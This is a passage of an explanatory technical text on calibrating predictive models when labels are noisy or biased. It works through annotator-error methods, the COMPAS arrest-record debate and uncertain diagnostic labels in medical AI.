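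If analysts know *d* and *f*, they can train a model on bad labels as though they were good ones. Training works by minimizing a loss, which is a penalty for predictions that don't fit the labels. Write *L*₁ for the penalty that a prediction would incur if the person has diabetes and *L*₀ for the penalty if not. Natarajan and colleagues replace these with corrected penalties:

$$\text{diagnosis: } \frac{(1-f)L_1 - (1-d)L_0}{d-f} \qquad\quad \text{no diagnosis: } \frac{d\,L_0 - f\,L_1}{d-f}$$

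For the uninsured, with *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0, the penalty is 2*L*₁ − *L*₀ for a person with a diagnosis and *L*₀ for a person without one. Each recorded case counts twice because doctors missed another case for each one they recorded, and *L*₀ is subtracted because the missed case was counted as healthy. Over the 1,000 people with a score of 0.3, the total is 300(2*L*₁ − *L*₀) + 700*L*₀ = 600*L*₁ + 400*L*₀, the same as the true labels would have given. In a test on artificial data, methods of this kind reached over 88% accuracy even with 40% of the labels corrupted.

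Correcting for label errors doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the same point about measuring calibration when errors are random, because only the average error rate in each bin matters. But dividing by *d* − *f* magnifies other mistakes. An error of one percentage point in the recorded rate becomes two points in the estimate of true risk when *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0, and ten points when *d* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.2.

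Developers often recalibrate a finished model by adjusting its scores to match held-out labels. If those labels contain errors, this can worsen the model's calibration to the truth. Hanada and Futami tested recalibration on four datasets, using simulated annotators whose error rates depended only on the true label. On mortgage data, the original model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.4% against the true labels. Recalibrating it to the annotators' average answers raised this to 11.4%, while the same method with corrected labels reduced it to 0.8%. Even with correction, one combination of method and dataset ended up worse than the original model.

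Another experiment in the same study used real annotators' labels for small pictures, grouped into animals and vehicles. Ordinary recalibration reduced the ECE against the annotators' labels from 2.8% to 0.5% but raised the ECE against the dataset's reference labels. A developer without the reference labels would have seen only the improvement.

*LWCal* (2026) proposes giving less weight to labels that a model's own scores contradict. This is sensible if the label errors are scattered, but a mistake if the model has already learned them.

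All the exact corrections depend on the error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck in practice, because analysts have to know the rates already or estimate them from clean labels, repeated noisy labels or further assumptions. For case-dependent noise, the standard correction in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) uses the error rates for each case, which people rarely have.

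### Estimating error rates from several annotators

When several people label the same items, their disagreements contain information about how often each of them is wrong. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for using it in 1979. For yes-or-no labels, it gives each annotator a separate *d* and *f* and proceeds as follows:

1. Guess the chance that each item is positive, for example from the share of annotators who said yes.
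2. Treat those chances as correct, and estimate the overall share of positives and each annotator's *d* and *f*.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the chance that each item is positive, giving more weight to the annotators who now look more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of a set of comments are toxic. Anna flags 90% of the toxic comments and 10% of the harmless ones, while Ben and Carl each flag 60% of the toxic comments and 40% of the harmless ones. If only Anna flags a comment, a majority vote labels it harmless. But the chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the comment is toxic and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is harmless, so the probability that the comment is toxic is 0.144/0.180, or 80%.

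The method can identify Anna as the most reliable of the three without any true labels. Each of them flags half of all comments, so two people flagging at random would both flag the same comment 25% of the time. Anna and Ben do so 29% of the time, as do Anna and Carl, but Ben and Carl do so only 26% of the time. If their errors are independent, two people can agree more often than chance only because both are responding to the truth, so Anna must be responding to it more reliably than Ben or Carl.

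Hanada and Futami explain that three annotators are enough only if their errors are independent given the true label and each person's error rates are the same for easy and hard items. The method also requires the assumption that the annotators are better than chance, because reversing every true label would fit their answers equally well. If Ben had copied Carl, their agreement would have wrongly raised their estimated accuracy and lowered Anna's.

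Two annotators are too few without more information. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two imperfect medical tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of the disease. In each population, they record how often each test is positive and how often both are. This gives six numbers for six unknowns: *d* and *f* for each test, and the share of sick people in each population. If the tests' errors are independent and their error rates are the same in both populations, there is exactly one solution in which each test is more often positive for the sick than for the healthy.

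Hanada and Futami apply this to AI by using people with high and low model scores as the two populations. They point out that with six observations and six unknowns, no data are left to test the assumptions. In the example above, insured and uninsured people could not serve as the two populations, because the method assumes doctors are equally good at finding diabetes in both, and they aren't. The analyst would have to split each group by score instead.

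### When all the annotators make the same mistake

Suppose three annotators label 100 harmless comments written in a dialect that none of them speaks. All three misread the same 20 comments as toxic, perhaps because of a word that is rude in standard English and friendly in the dialect. Dawid and Skene's method would find no errors because the annotators never disagree. A model that learns to associate the word with toxicity could give those 20 comments a score of 1 and the rest 0. It would then have 100% accuracy and an ECE of 0 when measured against the labels, but 80% accuracy and an ECE of 0.2 when measured against the truth.

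If each annotator had instead misread a random 20% of comments, all three would have made the same mistake on fewer than one comment in 100, and their disagreements would have revealed the problem. High agreement is therefore evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the annotators would have disagreed if they were wrong.

Language models used as annotators often make the same errors. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) examines 1,000 items that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude-2 and human experts had each labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Current models are far more capable, but the pattern of errors is still instructive. All three models flagged the same 4.3% of the items that the experts considered non-toxic. Given each model's rate of such errors, the figure would have been about 0.3% if the errors had been independent. All three also missed the same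 14.2% of the toxic items, compared with about 4.5% if their errors had been independent. When all three models labelled an item non-toxic, the experts considered it toxic about a quarter of the time.

Chen and colleagues attribute such overlap to shared training data, benchmarks and methods, and conclude that Dawid and Skene's approach can't be used for panels of language models. They also prove that without an outside restriction, the models' answers are compatible with any share of toxic items from 0 to 100%, because the answers might have nothing to do with toxicity. Assuming that toxic items get at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't help, because the two numbers could still be equal.

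### Audits, outside measures and bounds

Correcting a shared mistake requires evidence from a source that doesn't share it. People who speak the dialect could check a random sample of the comments. A sample of 20 would almost certainly include at least one misread comment. The sample has to be random, because a team that reviews only disputed labels would never look at the comments that everybody agreed on.

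A modest audit can distinguish between widely different estimates of the true risk. If a clinic gave reliable blood tests to 100 randomly chosen uninsured people with a score of 0.3, and 60 had diabetes, the 95% confidence interval for the true risk would run from about 0.5 to 0.7, which excludes 0.4. The result depends on the accuracy of the blood test and applies only to people like those in the sample.

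An audit can also supply error rates for use on other data. In the toxicity study, GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of all items, 79.5% of the toxic ones and 12.9% of the non-toxic ones. The formula for true risk also works for a whole dataset, and here it gives a toxic share of (0.562 − 0.129)/(0.795 − 0.129), or 65%. This matches the experts' figure, as it must when the error rates come from the same items. Chen and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that GPT-4 is at least as accurate as the audit suggests on both kinds of item. The share of toxic items then lies between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for chance error in the measured accuracy widens these bounds to 46.8% and 74.4%. The evidence can't narrow them further without stronger assumptions.

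Where nobody can observe the truth even for a sample, a second measurement that doesn't share the label's bias may help. In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) study reports of disaster damage in American counties. These reports depend partly on the severity of the disaster and partly on how well the county collects data, while measures such as sensor readings reflect severity but not the county's data collection. The method first uses such measures to estimate severity. It then finds counties whose reports seem distorted, matches them with others that had similar disasters, and takes the average difference in reported losses as the size of the bias.

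The method depends on the second measure being free of the bias in the first, and the data can't confirm that. For diabetes, pharmacy records would be a poor second measure, because people without a diagnosis don't get prescriptions. Blood sugar readings from a random survey would be much better. Vishnubhatla and colleagues report that the method recovers the bias accurately in simulations, where the true bias is known. In the real disaster data the true bias is unknown, so that case shows only that the method can be applied.

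If no such measure exists, analysts can still calculate how much their conclusions depend on the error rates. Mikhaeil and colleagues start from a probability distribution over the unknown rates, based on outside knowledge such as public health research on how common diabetes is. When that knowledge is limited, they recommend varying the rates and seeing how the predictions change. Fogliato and colleagues assume less. They calculate the best and worst cases for a given amount of label error, and apply this method to the COMPAS risk tool. The extremes arise when all the unrecorded offenders have the highest scores or all have the lowest. Both are unlikely, but the records alone can't rule them out.

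Bounds on the true risk are often enough to act on. Suppose an analyst knows only that doctors diagnose between half and three quarters of diabetes cases and make no mistaken diagnoses. A score of 0.3 that is calibrated to diagnoses then means a true risk between 0.4 and 0.6. That is enough for a doctor who orders a blood test whenever the risk is above 0.35, but a doctor with a cut-off of 0.5 needs a better estimate of how many cases go undiagnosed.

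## Can arrest records show that a risk score is calibrated?

Courts in most American states use risk scores, for example to help decide whom to release before trial. Researchers usually judge these scores by whether police later arrested the people scored. Both sides in the best-known dispute over such a score relied on arrests, although they disagreed about almost everything else. But arrests leave out undetected crimes, and a court cannot test a sample of defendants for those the way a clinic can test a sample of patients for undiagnosed diabetes.

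### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how ProPublica's journalists obtained scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for later arrests. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism and treated scores of 5 or more, on a scale of 1 to 10, as higher risk.

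| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk (the false positive rate). Among people with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk (the false negative rate).

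Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups. The rating's positive predictive value, the share of people with that rating who had a new arrest, was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The criminologist Anthony Flores and colleagues found that individual scores also corresponded to similar arrest rates in both groups, and called COMPAS calibrated. Their standard was weaker than statistical calibration, because a score of 7 had to mean the same chance of arrest for Black and white defendants but didn't have to mean a 70% chance.

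Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, then proved that a tool generally can't satisfy both sides. Chouldechova's result follows from an identity that holds within any group. If *p* is the share of the group with a new arrest, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

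In ProPublica's data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A tool with a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups would therefore have a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibrated scores. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same *p* or the predictions are perfect.

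All these figures concern arrests. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that it had tracked how many defendants were "arrested again", then wrote in the next sentence that about 60% of the higher-risk group "went on to commit new crimes". People often conflate arrests with crimes in this way. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, find that most tests for racial bias in risk tools effectively treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending.

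The arrest data also had ordinary errors. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the two-year dataset included too many people with new arrests because of a mistake over cut-off dates. Correcting it reduced the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, because each rate covers only people with the same outcome. But it inflated the positive predictive value, which a judge needs to know when a defendant has a high score.

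### How many hidden reoffenders would change the result?

In a 2020 study of noisy labels, Fogliato and colleagues examine how the COMPAS figures would change if some white defendants had reoffended without a new arrest. They call the share of such defendants α. For simplicity, they assume that police made no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants are complete, so α represents the additional undetected reoffending among white defendants.

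Write TP, FP, FN and TN for the shares of white defendants who were true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives according to the arrest records. The true rates, marked with asterisks, must then lie within these bounds:

$$\frac{FP-\alpha}{FP+TN-\alpha}\;\le\;\mathrm{FPR}^*\;\le\;\frac{FP}{FP+TN-\alpha}$$

$$\frac{FN}{FN+TP+\alpha}\;\le\;\mathrm{FNR}^*\;\le\;\frac{FN+\alpha}{FN+TP+\alpha}$$

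$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\;\le\;\mathrm{PPV}^*\;\le\;\frac{TP+\alpha}{TP+FP}$$

At α = 0.12, about 294 of the 2,454 white defendants in ProPublica's table would be hidden reoffenders, and white defendants would have reoffended at the rate recorded for Black defendants. The next table shows the results if COMPAS had rated all 294 as low risk, all 294 as higher risk, or the 294 in the same proportions as white defendants with a new arrest.

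| | Black, recorded | White, recorded | White, all hidden reoffenders low risk | White, same mix as recorded | White, all hidden reoffenders higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 29% | 16% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 60% | 48% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 59% | 77% | 94% |

The table shows that error rates can differ between the groups even if they reoffend at the same rate, although many people took the impossibility results to mean that the difference was a by-product of unequal recidivism. Even in the cases most favourable to COMPAS, white defendants have a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than Black defendants. In the fourth column, Northpointe's defence also fails, because a higher-risk rating means a 77% chance of reoffending for a white defendant and a 63% chance for a Black defendant.

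Northpointe had also argued that COMPAS ranked people equally well in both groups. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen recidivist has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-recidivist, and it was about 0.69 for each group. With α at 0.12, the true figure for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51 (hardly better than guessing) to 0.84.

The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is even more fragile. COMPAS could fail a standard calibration test with α at 0.04, and at 0.07 it would fail no matter which white defendants were the hidden reoffenders. Another test examines each score separately, and COMPAS would fail it with 20 hidden reoffenders if all of them had a score of 8. That is unlikely, but when Fogliato and colleagues ruled out such cases by assuming that at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score went undetected, the number needed rose only to 30.

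A score that looks miscalibrated against arrest records may also turn out to be calibrated once hidden reoffenders are counted. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission found that its tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders, and Fogliato and colleagues built a similar tool from the commission's data with the same apparent fault. Of 31,607 white offenders, 13,552 had a recorded reoffence. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being caught, or 6.9% of all reoffenders, the tool could have been calibrated. If police did miss that many, lowering white offenders' scores to match the records would appear to remove a bias but would make the tool underestimate their risk.

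### Are arrests for violent crime a better label?

Some researchers have tried to avoid the question of how many reoffenders police miss in each group by testing risk scores only against arrests for violent crime. Police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a stabbing than for carrying drugs, and the racial mix of violent offenders that victims describe in surveys is close to that of people arrested for violent crime.

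Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined over three million violent incidents that police recorded in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. They included only incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. These are the shares that led to an arrest:

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
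| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

If arrests for violent crime are biased here, the bias is in the opposite direction from that in the COMPAS reanalysis. Police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders, so arrest records missed a larger share of Black offenders.

Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders.

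The study suggests that arrest rates are low in places with more Black offenders because police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Departments may also record crimes differently. The data can't separate these explanations, and a regression that controlled for the circumstances of each crime didn't produce a stable result for race. In assaults on white victims, white offenders were more likely than others to be arrested, but in assaults on Black victims this link was weaker or reversed.

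Arrest records can make a risk score misleading even when arrests aren't racially biased. Suppose 40% of the people with a certain score commit one simple assault after release. At the recorded arrest rates, about 10% of them would have a new arrest in Memphis and about 22% in Nashville. A score that fits the average for the two cities would overstate the risk of arrest in Memphis and understate it in Nashville, even though people with that score are equally likely to commit an assault in both. Differences between offences can cause the same problem. Because few rapes lead to an arrest, a tool trained on arrests may rate sex offenders who are likely to commit rape as safer than people who are equally likely to commit aggravated assault.

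These arrest rates are too high because they leave out unreported crimes. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, used a national survey of crime victims to estimate how many crimes went unreported. Police learned of slightly less than half of violent offences (excluding murder), and about one in five of all such offences, reported or not, led to an arrest. The rate was 21% for white offenders and 17% for Black offenders, with large margins of error. After controlling for the circumstances of the crime, the racial difference nearly disappeared, except for robbery.

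That partly supports using violent arrests as a label, since a label can miss most crimes and still treat two groups alike on average. But checking a risk score against reoffending requires the chance that someone who reoffends has at least one new arrest, which can differ from the arrest rate per crime. If each offence independently carries a 20% chance of arrest, a person who commits one offence has a 20% chance of being arrested, and a person who commits three has a 49% chance of at least one arrest. Converting rearrest risk into reoffending risk therefore requires knowing how often people offend, and police records of incidents don't show which crimes were committed by the same person.

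### Drug and traffic offences

For less serious crimes, the evidence of bias against Black defendants is stronger. In surveys, white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to say they use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. Police find most of these offences by looking for them, so arrests depend on where officers patrol and whom they search.

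Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure how differences in the chance of arrest affect risk scores. They calculated four scores now in use for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Among people of the same sex and similar age with similar arrest records, Black people's scores were higher than white people's by 0.5 to 2.8% of the scale, depending on the tool. The researchers then used national surveys to estimate how often each group's offences led to arrest, and added simulated undetected crimes to each person's record. When they matched people on this fuller record, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11% of the scale.

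Arrests are an input to the scores as well as the outcome they predict. Suppose police catch one group for 1 in 20 drug offences and another for 1 in 40. A person who has committed 40 such offences will have, on average, two arrests in the first group and one in the second. A tool that counts prior arrests will then rate the person in the first group as riskier. Zilka and colleagues simulated the crimes they added from group averages, so their figures are estimates of how large the effect could be, not measurements of anyone's actual offending.

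The direction of the bias seems to depend on the offence, so the same correction for race would not fix both a score for violent rearrest and a score for any rearrest. The first may understate the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants, while the second may overstate it, because most arrests are for less serious crimes.

### When more information makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that adding information about a defendant can make a score less accurate when the label is a proxy. Their main example of such information is the defendant's neighbourhood.

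In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 100 frequent offenders, who each commit ten offences a year, and 100 occasional offenders, who each commit one. Each offence has a 50% chance of leading to arrest in the heavily policed neighbourhood and a 10% chance in the lightly policed one. The people of interest are those who were arrested at least once last year.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
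|---|---|---|
| Frequent offenders among them | 100 of 150 | 65 of 75 |
| Average offences next year | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Chance of an arrest next year | 83% | 58% |

Suppose two people were each arrested last year, one from a lightly policed neighbourhood and one from a heavily policed one. An arrest is stronger evidence of frequent offending where police catch few people, so the person from the lightly policed neighbourhood is likely to commit more crimes next year but less likely to be arrested. A model that uses neighbourhood will predict arrests correctly but rank the two people in the wrong order for crime. A model that uses only last year's arrest will give both a 75% chance of arrest, which is less accurate for arrests but doesn't reverse the order.

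The general condition compares two correlations. Let *X* be the information already in the model and *Z* the extra predictor. For models in which the prediction changes linearly with *Z*, leaving *Z* out is guaranteed not to increase the average squared error in predicting *Y\** if

$$\operatorname{sign}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y^*, Z \mid X) = -\operatorname{sign}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X).$$

In words, among people who are otherwise alike, *Z* goes up with the proxy but down with the target, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the target only by random error unrelated to the predictors, the usual advice to use more information holds.

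Arrest data show only the right-hand side of the condition. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with data on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. They trained one model on age and number of prior arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knew who had really reoffended, they simulated reoffending under different assumptions. The simpler model was better if, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend, and the larger model was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. In either case, a developer who checks the two models against held-out arrests will usually prefer the larger one.

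Someone who knows how policing differs between neighbourhoods has a better option than dropping the neighbourhood. In the example, knowing the 50% and 10% would let them use the neighbourhood to rank the two people correctly. Mikhaeil and colleagues show in simulations that modelling the arrest process in this way can work better than leaving the predictor out. It requires outside knowledge about how policing and offending are related, because several explanations will fit the same arrests.

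### Defendants who stayed in jail

Bail adds the problem of selective labels, since the records contain no outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same score. Judges release 600 of them, and 180 of those (30%) are arrested again. If judges chose at random, the risk for all 1,000 is probably about 30%. But judges presumably tried to detain the more dangerous defendants, using things they saw in court that aren't in the data. If none of the 400 detained defendants would have been arrested again, the rate for all 1,000 is 18%. If all of them would have been, it is 58%. Records of more defendants from the same courts wouldn't narrow this range.

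*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) narrows the range by assuming that the odds of an outcome in the hidden cases are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds in observed cases with the same recorded characteristics. With Γ = 2, between 18% and 46% of the detained defendants would have been arrested again if released, and the overall risk is between 25% and 36%. That is far more useful than 18% to 58%, but Γ can't be estimated from the data. A critic who thinks judges are very good at spotting danger will want a larger value.

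Mansouri's paper is mainly about a model's largest errors, but it also works out which hidden outcomes are most worth recovering. In a test on loan records, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in the best order removed 61% of the estimated uncertainty, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. Lenders and hospitals may be able to trace such outcomes, but a court can't find out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. It could only learn how similar people behave by releasing some of them.

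### When policing changes the record

Arrest records influence where police go, which influences the next set of records. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of drug crime, but a department starts with 60 patrols in one and 40 in the other. If each patrol makes the same number of arrests, the first district will have 60% of the arrests. A department that assigns next year's patrols in proportion to last year's arrests will send 60 there again, and the records will never show that the districts have equal drug crime. If the department gives the first district a larger share of patrols than its share of arrests, the difference will grow.

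This loop arises from police deployment, but it also affects risk scores. Residents of the first district accumulate more prior arrests, which raises their scores, and more new arrests, which makes the higher scores look accurate. Scores could also affect arrests directly. According to ProPublica, the COMPAS guide for practitioners notes that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. If closer supervision leads officers to detect more offences, a high score makes an arrest more likely even if it has no effect on behaviour. Supervision might instead prevent crime, which would make the score look too high.

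A score calibrated to arrests may not stay calibrated. Sampson (2026) built prediction instruments from data on children born in the 1980s and applied them to children born in the mid-1990s. The instruments overpredicted the later group's chance of arrest by more than 50%. Crime had declined in the meantime, but arrest records alone can't show how much of a change in arrest rates comes from behaviour and how much from policing.

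### What arrest-based scores can still do

A judge without a score must also make a prediction, and she usually sees the same arrest record. Zilka and colleagues cite several studies in which statistical predictions of crime and violence were more accurate than those of judges or probation officers. Those comparisons generally depend on recorded outcomes too, so they can't show which is better at predicting undetected crime. But nobody has shown that unaided judges correct for uneven policing. Criticism of the label therefore gives us much more reason to doubt a score's accuracy than to think a judge would do better without the score.

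Better predictions also don't necessarily lead to better decisions. When judges in Virginia adopted a risk tool, incarceration and crime rates didn't change, and there was no evidence of a change in racial disparities in sentencing. It isn't known how much the judges considered the tool.

Doubts about arrest data also affect claims that making a risk score fairer harms public safety. Adjusting a score to equalise error rates usually makes it less accurate at predicting arrests, and some scholars regard this as a harm to public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that a score that predicts a biased label less accurately need not be worse at predicting actual crime. This is true, but they also say that reliable data on who commits crimes doesn't exist, and without such data it is just as hard to show that an adjusted score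 predicts crime better. The evidence on violent offences makes it risky to assume that any adjustment in favour of Black defendants makes the score more accurate at predicting crime.

For some purposes, rearrest is the outcome that matters. A sheriff who needs to know how many released defendants will be back in jail next month doesn't need an estimate of undetected crime, so an arrest-based score can be fully calibrated for her purpose if policing stays much the same. A defence lawyer may want the same forecast to warn a client. But a judge who detains people to protect the public needs to predict crime itself, because victims suffer whether or not police make an arrest. If she treats a 30% chance of rearrest as a 30% chance of reoffending, she may be too lenient where police solve few crimes, and she may jail people because of expected police errors where mistaken arrests are common.

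## Can a diagnosis serve as ground truth for medical AI?

Hospitals can often check a doubtful diagnosis. A biopsy can show whether a mole is a melanoma, and a patient's later health can show whether her doctor was right to send her home. This should make medicine one of the easier fields in which to calibrate trust in AI. In practice, though, developers often score medical AI against labels that are easier to obtain, such as one doctor's reading of an image or a billing code. Even the best labels sometimes measure something other than what matters to the patient.

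### From later events to billing codes

A reference standard is the test or expert judgement that doctors score a diagnosis against. The table ranks the common ones by how close they usually come to the target outcome, which here is a disease that will harm the patient.

| Source of the label | What it offers | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Later events, such as a stroke or death | Direct evidence of harm | They take years to appear, and treatment can prevent them |
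| Pathology | Examination of the tissue itself | Only patients who had a biopsy have a result, and pathologists disagree about borderline cases |
| Panel of experts | Protection against one doctor's slips | Members may share a mistake or lack the same information |
| Single reader | Medical judgement at low cost | One doctor's habits and slips become the right answer |
| Billing codes | Records for millions of patients | They show what doctors looked for and charged for |

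The ranking of these labels depends on the purpose. Bills are the best label for a finance department that wants to forecast spending. Later events can be misleading labels when a model's warnings help doctors prevent harm. Suppose a model warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If her doctors give antibiotics in time and she recovers, a simple comparison with the outcome will count the warning as a false alarm.

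Pathology has the problem of selective labels, because only moles that are biopsied get a diagnosis from pathology. Suppose 50 of 1,000 moles are melanomas, and a model flags 100 moles, including 40 of the melanomas. Doctors biopsy all 100 flagged moles and a random tenth of the other 900, which finds one of the ten melanomas the model missed. The model caught 40 of the 41 melanomas confirmed by biopsy, or 98%, but only 40 of all 50, or 80%. An analyst can correct this by counting each biopsied mole that the model didn't flag ten times, but only because the doctors chose those moles at random.

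Pathologists also differ more on some diagnoses than on others. In 2015 Joann Elmore and colleagues compared 115 American pathologists' readings of breast biopsies with the diagnoses of an expert panel. The pathologists agreed with the panel on 96% of invasive cancers but only 48% of cases of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. How often a model agrees with a single pathologist is therefore a much less reliable measure of its accuracy for atypia than for invasive cancer.

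### When dermatologists disagree about a photograph

Many skin conditions never lead to a biopsy, so developers often rely on dermatologists' diagnoses from photographs. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) examined how disagreement among dermatologists affects a model's measured accuracy. The models chose among 419 conditions. Each dermatologist gave a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that might explain the photograph.

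The usual way to combine the lists gives a condition one point if a dermatologist ranks it first, half a point if second, a third of a point if third, and so on. Tied conditions split the points for their position. Dividing each condition's points by the total gives its share, which Stutz and colleagues call its plausibility.

In one case, six dermatologists looked at a growth that might have been a haemangioma, a harmless cluster of blood vessels. Two ranked haemangioma first, one ranked it second, and one put it in a three-way tie for first. That gives it 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 2.83 of the 8.67 total points, or 33%. Melanoma gets 2.33 points, or 27%, and six other conditions share the remaining 40%. Haemangioma therefore becomes the voted label, although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed haemangioma.

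Two models each listed three possible conditions for this case. Both lists included haemangioma, so the usual scoring would count both as correct, but only one included melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues instead treat the shares as uncertain estimates. One of their methods draws 1,000 alternative sets of shares scattered around the original ones:

$$\lambda^{(1)},\dots,\lambda^{(1000)} \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\gamma\lambda)$$

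λ is the original set of shares, and γ sets how far to trust the dermatologists. A larger γ keeps the draws closer to λ. The model's adjusted accuracy for a case is the proportion of draws in which the top condition is on the model's list. The model that left out melanoma scored 0.52 by this method, and the model that included it scored 0.99. A second method, which treats each ranked list as a series of random picks, gave them scores of 0.70 and 1.

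The draws mainly capture annotation uncertainty, which comes from having only a few possibly mistaken opinions. Inherent uncertainty remains when the photograph doesn't show enough to settle the diagnosis. If 600 dermatologists looked at the growth and 90% favoured melanoma, the original six were an unlucky sample. If the 600 split evenly between melanoma and haemangioma, we would know the split precisely but not the diagnosis.

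Stutz and colleagues discussed the most uncertain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a few cases to careless or inexperienced annotators. This check was informal, but it suggests that hiring more dermatologists or asking them to talk until they agree would often produce a more definite label without adding evidence for it.

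At least a quarter of the cases had substantial annotation uncertainty. With a medium value of γ, the share of cases in which a model's three suggestions included the top condition varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws. That variation could easily be larger than the gap between two products a hospital is comparing. When models also had to find the second and third most likely conditions, their accuracy fell sharply and their ranking changed.

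Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many cases still had evidence for more than one level. A claim that a model is 90% accurate on high-risk cases therefore depends on which cases were classified as high risk.

The 4-point range depends on γ, whose right value nobody knows, and it leaves out any mistake that all the dermatologists share. It is therefore not a margin of error around the models' true accuracy.

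### Comparing AI with doctors on uncertain cases

Uncertain labels can also hide a difference between a model and a doctor. Rikhye and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, compared an AI and dermatologists on cases that a separate panel of three had labelled. These are the shares of cases in which the labelled condition was among the top three suggestions, for two sets of patients:

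| Panel's opinions | First set: AI | First set: dermatologists | Second set: AI | Second set: dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 82% | 92% | 72% | 95% |
| Two of three agreed | 75% | 75% | 76% | 87% |
| All three disagreed | 63% | 62% | 62% | 73% |

In the first set, the AI seems to catch up with the dermatologists as cases get harder, but the labels also become less certain, which limits how well anyone can score. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answers are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If experts split evenly on a yes-or-no question and the label records one side, an expert will match it about half the time, the same as a coin flip. Equal scores on such cases are therefore weak evidence of equal skill. In the second set, however, the dermatologists kept an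 11-point lead even where the panel disagreed completely, so a real difference can still be visible.

Datasets often lack the information needed to study this. One public skin dataset merges three dermatologists' diagnoses into a single list without recording who made which. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares models with individual dermatologists on 318 cases from this dataset, so it had to reconstruct the separate opinions. Each dermatologist listed diagnoses in descending order of confidence, so a rise in confidence suggests where the next dermatologist's list begins.

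### Prediction sets calibrated to a voted label

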